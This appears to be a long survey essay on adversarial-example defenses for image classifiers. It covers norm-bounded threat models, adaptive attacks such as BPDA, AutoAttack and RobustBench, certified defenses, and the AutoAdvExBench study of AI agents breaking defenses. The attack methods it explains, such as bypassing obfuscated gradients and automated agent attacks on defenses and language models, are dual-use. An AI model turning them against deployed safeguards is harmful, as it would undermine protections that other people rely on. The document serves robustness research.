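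Carlini had expected to find that defenses had undeniably improved. He was most worried that these papers had failed in the same way as the earlier ones, despite arguing at length that they had avoided the known flaw. He attributed this partly to a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each leading conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few were likely to reach reviewers who had never evaluated a defense.

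### What the norm bound contributed

The norm bound was most useful after an attack had succeeded, because it made the result hard to dispute. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses before publishing. All but one, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. A vaguer promise would have left them room to argue, as it did for InstaHide's designers.

The bound did much less to help researchers find attacks. BPDA and averaging over randomness both recover a useful direction for changing the image, and the bound only determines how far the attacker may go. Both techniques require knowledge of the defense. An attacker can't replace a rounding step without knowing that it exists, or average over random choices without knowing how the defense makes them. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that one of the input transformations might hold up better against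 an attacker who didn't know exactly how it rebuilt the image. The white-box assumption therefore contributed more to the attacks than the norm bound did, and it could just as well be combined with a different limit on the attacker.

Published code also mattered. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete code available when Athalye and colleagues studied them, and their one known error came from having to rebuild a defense. Code for all thirteen defenses studied in 2020 was public or available on request.

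A precise claim also stays unrefuted if nobody tests it, and few people did. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together found 18 defenses less robust than reported. Carlini co-wrote all three, as well as the 2020 study. It is hard to know how long the false claims would have gone unrefuted without his work.

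This helps explain how researchers refuted so many defenses, but not why the claims kept being wrong. Gilmer and colleagues gave two explanations for what they called a "cycle of falsification". One was that papers on detecting adversarial examples left it unclear whether the attacker or the defender moves first. To fix this, a paper must state its threat model precisely, but it doesn't need a norm bound.

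Gilmer and colleagues' other explanation was that robustness under a norm bound is hard to measure, because a weak attack makes a defense look strong. They found it "disquieting" that the field relied so heavily on a single measure when later work so often overturned the reported values. This explanation fits the ICLR and 2020 defenses better. Those papers stated a norm, a budget and a white-box attacker, so the rules were clear enough, but they still overestimated robustness because they tested the defenses with weak attacks.

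A precise threat model allowed skilled outsiders to show conclusively that a defense had failed, but it didn't give its builders the skill, time or incentive to find this out first. Defenders of norm bounds sometimes claim more than this record supports. Still, the repeated failures don't show that vaguer claims would have served the field better, because researchers would have been just as likely to fool themselves and others would have had more trouble proving them wrong.

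### Automating adaptive attacks

If precise claims get tested only when an expert has the time, automation could make a large difference. But Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses and each attack needed careful tuning.

Tramèr and Carlini, two of the four researchers who wrote this, later helped test it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents (language models that can run programs and revise their work) can break image-classifier defenses by themselves. The team started with 612,495 papers, narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run. Some of these papers had several versions of a defense, so the benchmark includes 51 real-world defenses. The team added 24 more from a self-study course, with short code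 written for teaching.

The agent receives the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the budget. The budget is the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 real-world defenses. The team then built an agent that works through four stages, as a human expert would: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend the attack to many steps. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for real-world code in the March 2025 version of the study, this agent broke 11.

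| Stage | Defenses that got through it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Attack with a single step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

So half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had to devise any attack. No model beat any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Obfuscated gradients were a more fundamental obstacle. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixels, which let the program run but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense's gradient didn't help an attack, the agent never found the right fix.

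Agents improved quickly. By July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a combination of agents could break 37% of the real-world defenses and 87% of the teaching examples. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at working with large, messy programs, so agents today can probably break well over 37% of the real-world defenses.

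Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which a model could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the March results much, since giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. They also warn against treating each successful attack as a definitive refutation, because they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings.

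These results contradict the 2020 statement if it means that every adaptive attack needs a human expert. They are compatible with its narrower point that no fixed recipe works against every defense, because the agents write and revise a separate attack for each one, as a human evaluator would. Agents can also improve the general methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised language-model attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Claudini* calls for this kind of automated search to be the minimum bar for evaluating defenses.

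The norm bound is more useful to an agent than it was to Carlini or Tramèr, who could look at an altered image and judge whether it was a fair attack. An agent needs a score after every attempt, and with a fixed bound, a short program can provide one by checking the size of each change and counting the errors. The agent can then keep revising its attack without waiting for a person to judge each attempt.

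## How much progress the norm-bounded measure has recorded

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% in 2018 to about 75% in 2025. The dataset and the attacker's limits stayed the same, so the figures are comparable if the attacks used to measure them were equally thorough. Many defenders had tested their own defenses with weak attacks, so researchers needed a test whose strength didn't depend on the defender's skill.

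### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein provided such a test in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run without anyone having to choose settings such as the step size. Croce and colleagues run them in sequence, and each attack works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Projected gradient descent, with automatic step sizes, tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual training loss.
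2. The same search tries to raise a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. The FAB attack aims at particular wrong labels and looks for the smallest change that produces one.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if it survives all four.

The second loss guards against a simple way of hiding gradients. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, its labels stay the same, but the cross-entropy loss on a correctly labeled image can get so close to zero that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The difference of logits ratio is

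loss = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. With scores of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, so the attack can still make progress. The loss rises above zero when a wrong class takes the lead.

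AutoAttack lowered the scores of almost all the published defenses that researchers tested with it. The four defenses at the bottom of the RobustBench leaderboard, all from 2019 and 2020, label at least 89% of clean images correctly but less than 2% under attack. The k-Winners-Take-All defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%.

Even that figure was too high. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which does not use the model's weights, had lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks. They repeated Square Attack from 30 random starting points, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

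### Which defenses RobustBench accepts

A fixed set of attacks can't reliably evaluate every design, so RobustBench restricts what defenders may submit. A classifier must generally have nonzero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimization loop before producing an output. These rules exclude the three designs that Athalye and colleagues had linked to obfuscated gradients. RobustBench makes an exception for defenses with a concrete provable guarantee. Entrants must also publish a paper and share their trained model with the maintainers, who run the evaluation themselves.

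The rules might keep an effective randomized defense off the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, but they decided that reliable scores mattered more than covering every kind of defense.

AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some accepted defenses, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy found with any attack. The corrections are largest for add-ons to models that are already robust. One such add-on, MeanSparse, smooths out small variations in a network's internal values. Another, a neural ODE block, processes the network's internal representation of the image in a way meant to settle at stable points.

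| Add-on | Original model | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

AutoAttack recorded a gain in all four cases. Better attacks then pushed accuracy below that of the original model, so the add-ons had hindered AutoAttack without making the model more robust. For MeanSparse, a gradient attack with BPDA was enough. (The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate leaderboard for that dataset, which has 100 classes.)

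The uncorrected scores still appear in recent papers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and therefore names the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. Relying on AutoAttack is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but a new component still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

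### CIFAR-10 from 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main steps at a budget of 8/255.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | adversarial training |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 84.92% | a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | extra photographs without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | a much larger network, with extra photographs |
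| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and more computation |
| 2025 | 74.97% | 95.76% | a different architecture and longer training |

All but the last row come from RobustBench. The 53.08% model faced a marginally smaller budget, about 7.9/255.

Extra data produced the largest gains. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those without resisting attacks on new ones. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large architecture with and without additional photographs, and robust accuracy was 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. A smaller network trained with additional photographs reached 62.76%, so in that comparison the extra data added nearly nine points, while using the larger network added about three.

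Researchers later replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million synthetic images to train the model that scored 73.71%. That model still led the leaderboard in April 2026.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a higher score of 74.97% under AutoAttack. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to compare with one another, and earlier attempts to make them robust on small datasets had fallen short. Changing the architecture alone did little, since a mid-sized transformer reached 71.31%, compared with 71.07% for the previous leader.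 The 74.97% came from a larger transformer trained for five times as long. Synthetic images were essential. In a shorter experiment, making nine-tenths of the training images synthetic raised accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack to 73.8%, from 56.9% with the original images alone.

RobustBench does not list the transformer, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model there dated from 2024, so the lack of recent entries may reflect less upkeep of the list as well as slower research. Between these two models, the record rose by only 1.3 points after 2024.

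Weak attacks alone are unlikely to explain these gains. Attackers have worked on the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues for years, and by 2021 the two best attacks on it differed by only 0.03 points. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. The attacker's advantage, meaning clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, fell from 43.1 points in 2018 to 20.0 for the leaderboard's top model. It is 20.8 points for the transformer, which gained more on clean images than on attacked ones.

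### ImageNet

The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a record of 38.61% on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes in architecture and training, such as using convolutions to process the image before a transformer receives it, made a significant difference.

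In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) then raised the record by 11.4 points to 71.0%. They trained a network with a billion parameters on a dataset of about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks and finished with larger images and stronger attacks. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images for the first stage cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Wang and colleagues report that the final model labeled 83.9% of clean images correctly.

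Bunzel's survey of RobustBench's ImageNet entries has a top score of 62.12%, so that leaderboard understates the best published result by almost nine points.

### Randomized smoothing

All the records so far are upper bounds, which a better attack could lower. Randomized smoothing provides a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain ℓ2 size can alter a classifier's prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the method's standard guarantee in 2019.

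The method starts with any classifier f. To label an image x, it makes many copies, adds independent random noise to every color value in each copy, and returns the label that f chooses most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Call this smoothed classifier g. Suppose that f gives a noisy copy of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and gives it any other particular label with probability at most p_B, where p_A is larger than p_B. The theorem states that g still answers A for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

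R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If only p_A is known, setting p_B to its maximum possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.25, on a scale where full brightness is 1, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", then R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Any change with an ℓ2 size below 0.32 therefore leaves g's label as "cat". If f labels 99% of the copies "cat", R grows to 0.58.

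The proof works by finding the worst possible f. For a push in a given direction, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the push. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.32. Moving x by less than that leaves more than half of the copies there. Changing the majority vote for any other classifier with the same p_A takes at least as large a push.

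In practice, p_A has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25, the largest radius that this many samples can certify is therefore about 0.95.

That is enough for RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but not for its ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes of up to ℓ2 size 1.74 to a CIFAR-10 image. Covering changes that large with σ = 0.5 would require f to give the same label to at least 99.97% of the noisy copies, even though the noise has a standard deviation of half the brightness range.

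Other kinds of certificate work directly with ℓ∞ changes. For one 2020 model, RobustBench lists a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, both at 8/255, so the model's true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Training the network so that the proof works has made it a much weaker classifier. This, rather than a loose proof, is therefore the main reason its proven accuracy is 41 points below the leaderboard's best score.

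The true gap may be smaller, because RobustBench focuses on accuracy under attack and refers readers elsewhere for methods designed for proofs. More recent certified models also tend to be tested under different limits. *LipShiFT* (2025), a certifiable vision transformer, was tested under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, and did not match LiResNet, the strongest certifiable network in its comparison. A certificate at that budget covers less than a third of the distance allowed on RobustBench's ℓ2 track, so even an excellent result would not close the gap at 8/255.

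### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much more could be gained from larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. The formula also makes B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

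When the images are high quality, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. For example, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for a network about nine times larger and eleven times as many images. The 2023 record holder had used too large a network and too little data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

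The long-term forecast was less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic synthetic data, partly because some of the altered images mislead people too. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The study's best model had taken a little over 10^21 operations.

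Such a forecast extends a curve to hundreds of millions of times more computation than the data cover. It also assumes the same training method and the same family of networks, WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' transformer shows that another architecture can do at least slightly better, but its score is still 15 points below the predicted limit, too low to test it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the estimate of a plateau near 90%. The forecast is best read as a warning that further progress with the same methods would take an enormous amount of computation, since a better algorithm could change the amount needed.

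### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely report how well an undefended model does on the same task. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. On average, the robust models had lower clean accuracy than their undefended counterparts, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half the models, Bunzel had to use an undefended network with a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the average losses were 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

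The averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 95.76%, above the 94.78% of RobustBench's undefended reference network, though that network had no synthetic training data. The accuracy lost to robustness therefore depends a good deal on the model chosen for comparison.

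There is a theoretical reason to expect robustness to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which one feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that combines the weak features can be almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker can reverse all their correlations with small changes. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof applies to an invented task, however, and clean and robust accuracy rose together on CIFAR-10, which shows that real models were not yet at such a limit.

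The newer models also offer a better trade between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones. Compared with an undefended classifier that gets 95% of clean images right and no attacked ones, the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues makes fewer errors overall only if attacks are more than about 15% of inputs, based on the leaderboard's scores. For the leaderboard's top model, that threshold is 1.8%, or 7.3% when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of clean images right. All three figures assume attackers who stay within 8/255.

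### Does a better score mean a better model?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure loses much of its value once people target it. Robust accuracy seems an obvious case, because adversarial training directly minimizes the loss that the test measures. Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training, improved by methods such as adding data or stopping training early. Gains since then have come largely from more synthetic data and computation. Goodfellow had hoped for an idea that would also work outside the norm bound, but there is little sign of one in this record.

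The models have learned to resist small changes in general, at least to images like those in the dataset, so their scores reflect more than training for the benchmark. The test images are new to the models, and AutoAttack uses attacks that differ from the one used in training, including one that doesn't use gradients. Defenses that make AutoAttack overestimate their robustness are closer to what Goodhart's law describes, and the leaderboard's second column reveals some of them.

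The stronger reply is that training for this narrow measure also improves performance on tests outside it. Croce and colleagues tested RobustBench models on three variations of CIFAR-10: newly collected photographs, images from another source, and images with ordinary defects such as noise and blur. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on all three. They usually had higher clean accuracy too, so some of this improvement may only reflect that they were better classifiers. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model, trained only against ℓ∞ changes, also set records for robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes.

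Croce and colleagues cite further studies that used robust networks for transfer learning, where a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. Others used them for interpretability. An ordinary network's gradient with respect to an image's pixels looks mostly like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues found that a robust network's gradient tends to follow edges and shapes that people recognize. This makes sense, because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a tiny change can erase.

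Some side effects are harmful. The robust CIFAR-10 models were usually underconfident, with an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. A simple rescaling of the outputs removed most of the difference. Robust models trained against ℓ∞ changes were also worse at detecting images from outside the ten classes.

It is also unclear whether the by-products keep improving as the score rises. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The labels from the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas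 the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

The near-50% average is not very surprising, because when two classifiers always give opposite answers to a two-way question, their rates of agreement with people must add up to 100%. The more informative result is that none of the four came out ahead, although a classifier that judged images as people do would have matched them more than 85% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

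Among those 17 models, higher robust accuracy was not associated with closer agreement with people. The sample is small and all the models were already robust, so the result doesn't contradict earlier findings that robust models resemble human vision more closely than ordinary ones do. Together, these results suggest that adversarial training has some benefits beyond the norm bound, but that a few more points on the leaderboard may not increase those benefits.

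## Whether small-perturbation robustness is necessary for stronger guarantees

Defenders of norm bounds claim that a model with a bad score can't withstand realistic attackers, but they don't claim that a good score is enough. Carlini and colleagues write that "it is almost certainly the case" that a model which fails against small changes also fails under more realistic threat models. Rando and colleagues likewise describe norm-bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient. If they are right, even the best CIFAR-10 classifiers, at about 75% robust accuracy, don't meet the minimum for any stronger guarantee.

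### The inclusion argument

The claim has a simple logical core. Let S be the set of changes that one threat model allows and T the set that another allows, and suppose that T contains everything in S. An image is robust under T only if the model labels it correctly after every change in T. Those changes include all of S, so the image is also robust under S. It follows that

robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S

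Gilmer and colleagues, who criticize norm bounds, rely on the same reasoning when they say that a more powerful attacker can always mimic a weaker one.

Suppose S contains changes of up to 8/255 per color value, and T contains those changes plus rotations of up to 30 degrees. Out of 100 test images, a model classifies 60 correctly under every change in S but can be fooled on the other 40. An attacker with T can use the same changes on those 40. If rotations also fool the model on 15 of the first 60, robust accuracy under T is 45%. If they fool it on none of them, it is 60%. A defender who wants more than 60% under T has to make the model robust on some of the 40 images, which also raises robust accuracy under S.

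This is useful to testers, because T may be too vague or too large to search. If a developer claims 70% accuracy against any attacker who preserves a picture's content, a tester can refute the claim by lowering accuracy to 60% with small changes. This requires agreement that the small changes preserve the content, but not a full definition of "content".

The inclusion also requires the attacker with T to know as much about the model as the small-perturbation attacker, have as many attempts and as much computing time, and benefit from the same errors. Suppose a white-box attacker can fool the model on 40 of the 100 images, but an attacker without the weights, who gets five tries per image, finds a harmful change for only three. The model is then 97% accurate against the weaker attacker, above the supposed ceiling of 60%. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social media site that bans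 a user after one attempt to upload a prohibited picture. That user may make any visible change but has little chance to search for an invisible one. Attacks built on a substitute model sometimes transfer and narrow this gap, but they are not guaranteed to.

The argument that small-perturbation robustness is necessary works best for an attacker who has a copy of the model, can set every pixel of a file, and only has to preserve its content. An example is someone who has obtained a copyright filter and wants to stream a boxing match past it. Gilmer and colleagues treat an undetectable change as content-preserving by definition, so this attacker can do everything an attacker limited to undetectable changes can.

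Defending against attackers who also choose their starting image requires much more small-perturbation robustness than one might expect from the usual scores. If 40 of 100 images have a harmful small change, such an attacker will use one of the 40, and even a robust accuracy of 99% would leave one image to use.

The argument also applies when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues list progress toward human-level abilities as a separate reason to study adversarial examples. A classifier that labels every picture as people do must, by definition, keep the same label after any change that doesn't affect the label people give.

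### Attackers who cannot make small changes everywhere

A norm-bounded attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but many realistic attackers cannot. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) points out that a physical object may fill only a small part of a photograph, so someone who alters the object controls only some of the pixels. Researchers model this person as a patch attacker, who can change a region of limited size in any way but cannot change the rest of the image. According to *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), an earlier patch attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a square of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the picture.

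A norm-bounded attacker can shift the whole image by 8/255 but can't paint a patch, which is all a patch attacker can do. Neither attacker's set of allowed changes contains the other's, so we can't use the inequality to compare the two scores.

An invented classifier shows how much they can differ. Suppose each photograph is divided into 100 blocks. Every block of a cat photograph has a faint texture of strength +0.02, on a scale where full brightness is 1, and every block of a dog photograph has the same texture reversed, with strength −0.02. The classifier measures the texture in each block and takes a majority vote, with one vote per block.

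| Attacker | Effect on a cat photograph | Votes for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that touches up to 10 blocks | any texture in those blocks | at least 90 |
| Changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, everywhere | strength drops from +0.02 to −0.011 in every block | 0 |

This classifier's robust accuracy is 100% against the patches and 0% against the small changes. A security guard who worried only about the patches could use it safely, even though it lacks the robustness to small changes that is supposedly the minimum requirement.

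The same thing happens with real networks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attacker who can shift an image by up to three pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. The network was about 83% accurate against that attacker but 0.0% accurate under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, half the usual budget.

Malware authors have to keep the program running, so they can't slightly change every feature that a detector measures. Training against norm-bounded changes may still help. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) cites an earlier study by Tong and others, which found that such training can protect malware detectors against changes an attacker could really make. One possible explanation is that every workable change to the malware stays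 within the norm budget. That would make norm-bounded robustness sufficient against this attacker without making it necessary.

So the "almost certainly" of Carlini and colleagues depends on an empirical assumption as well as on inclusion. The assumption is that a model fooled by tiny changes relies on fragile patterns that other attackers can exploit too. This is a good assumption about ordinary networks. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's undefended CIFAR-10 network was 95.7% accurate on clean images, 0.0% under small ℓ∞ changes and 5.9% under rotations and shifts. But it is a poor assumption about a network trained against one particular attacker, as the rotation-trained network shows.

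### Budgets that change the correct label

The argument also assumes that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is scored as correct even though it is wrong.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that people see something different but the model's answer stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing what people see.

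One of their illustrations is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. It resists most small changes because, for example, moving a pixel from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change the network's input. But an attacker can add strokes at a brightness of 0.45, which are visible to a person but turned black before they reach the network. A picture of a 1 and a picture of a 4 can therefore become identical inputs.

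They also show that a nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses, in different places. The classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 around the same center. It measures the point's distance from the center but ignores ten of the dimensions. It is almost always right on random points, because those ten contribute little to the distance. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its distance lies in the ignored dimensions, and the classifier then wrongly places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add distance in the ignored dimensions until it really is on the outer sphere, while the classifier still places it on the inner one. A test that uses only ordinary adversarial examples would find no weakness on the inner sphere.

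*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) explains why choosing a better perturbation budget may not solve the problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a picture into another class has size 5, while some harmless change, such as a slight shift, has size 8. A model that is robust only within a budget below 5 may still fail on the harmless change, but one that is robust within a budget of 8 must also ignore the change that alters the class. Solving this completely requires a distance measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Anyone who had such a measure could classify perfectly by keeping one labeled example of each class and choosing the nearest, so finding the measure is as hard as the original classification task.

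Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within fixed ℓ∞ limits to see how often the labels change. Their program looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the image toward it. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

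| Method | Budget | Images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

People had no trouble with the unaltered digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 of 100.

If 21 of 100 images have an allowed change that makes people see another digit, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 79% on those images. The network in the MNIST challenge still scores 88% at the same perturbation budget after years of attacks. The two figures come from different samples, and 100 images give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that part of the network's score may come from keeping the original label on images that people would read as another digit.

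The larger budget produced a clearer failure. A certified defense by Zhang and others was proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program had altered, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the wrong behavior for images whose correct label has changed.

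Training for more robustness made this worse. When people saw a new digit in an image at a budget of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, while a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 agreed 16% of the time. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones, although budgets that small are much less likely to change a digit. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but not enough to match the undefended network at large budgets.

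MNIST is an extreme case because its budgets are ten times the usual ones for color photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it is the only image dataset on which models resist large changes, and they expect the same trade-off elsewhere once models become robust enough. They cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and note that some defenses were designed to resist changes of 32/255. The standard budget of 8/255 is much smaller, but it does not entirely rule out misleading changes.

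### Human errors on altered CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how well people classify images altered within the standard perturbation budget. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team labeled the altered images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labeled the originals. GPT-4 also labeled the altered images.

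On average, the three people correctly labeled about 64% of the altered images they were shown, about 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. If they had also correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would have been 90.46%.

The team then counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the model, for example because the attack had drawn a recognizable animal of the wrong kind. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

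The study had only three participants, all from the research team. The estimate of 90.46% is also hard to interpret. It rests on the favorable assumption that people make no errors on the other 7,371 images. But about a third of the errors it counts may have nothing to do with the attack, because people also mislabeled some of the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide. The attack was also designed to fool the model, and one designed to fool people might succeed more often.

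Even so, the result helps to correct the inclusion argument. If a change really turns a picture into a frog, a realistic attacker gains nothing when the model labels it a frog. In the example with 100 images, suppose 4 of the 40 failures are of this kind and those images have no other harmful change. The ceiling on robust accuracy under T then rises from 60% to 64%. A perfect score under the norm-bounded rules can't be a requirement for any guarantee, because even a perfect classifier wouldn't achieve that score.

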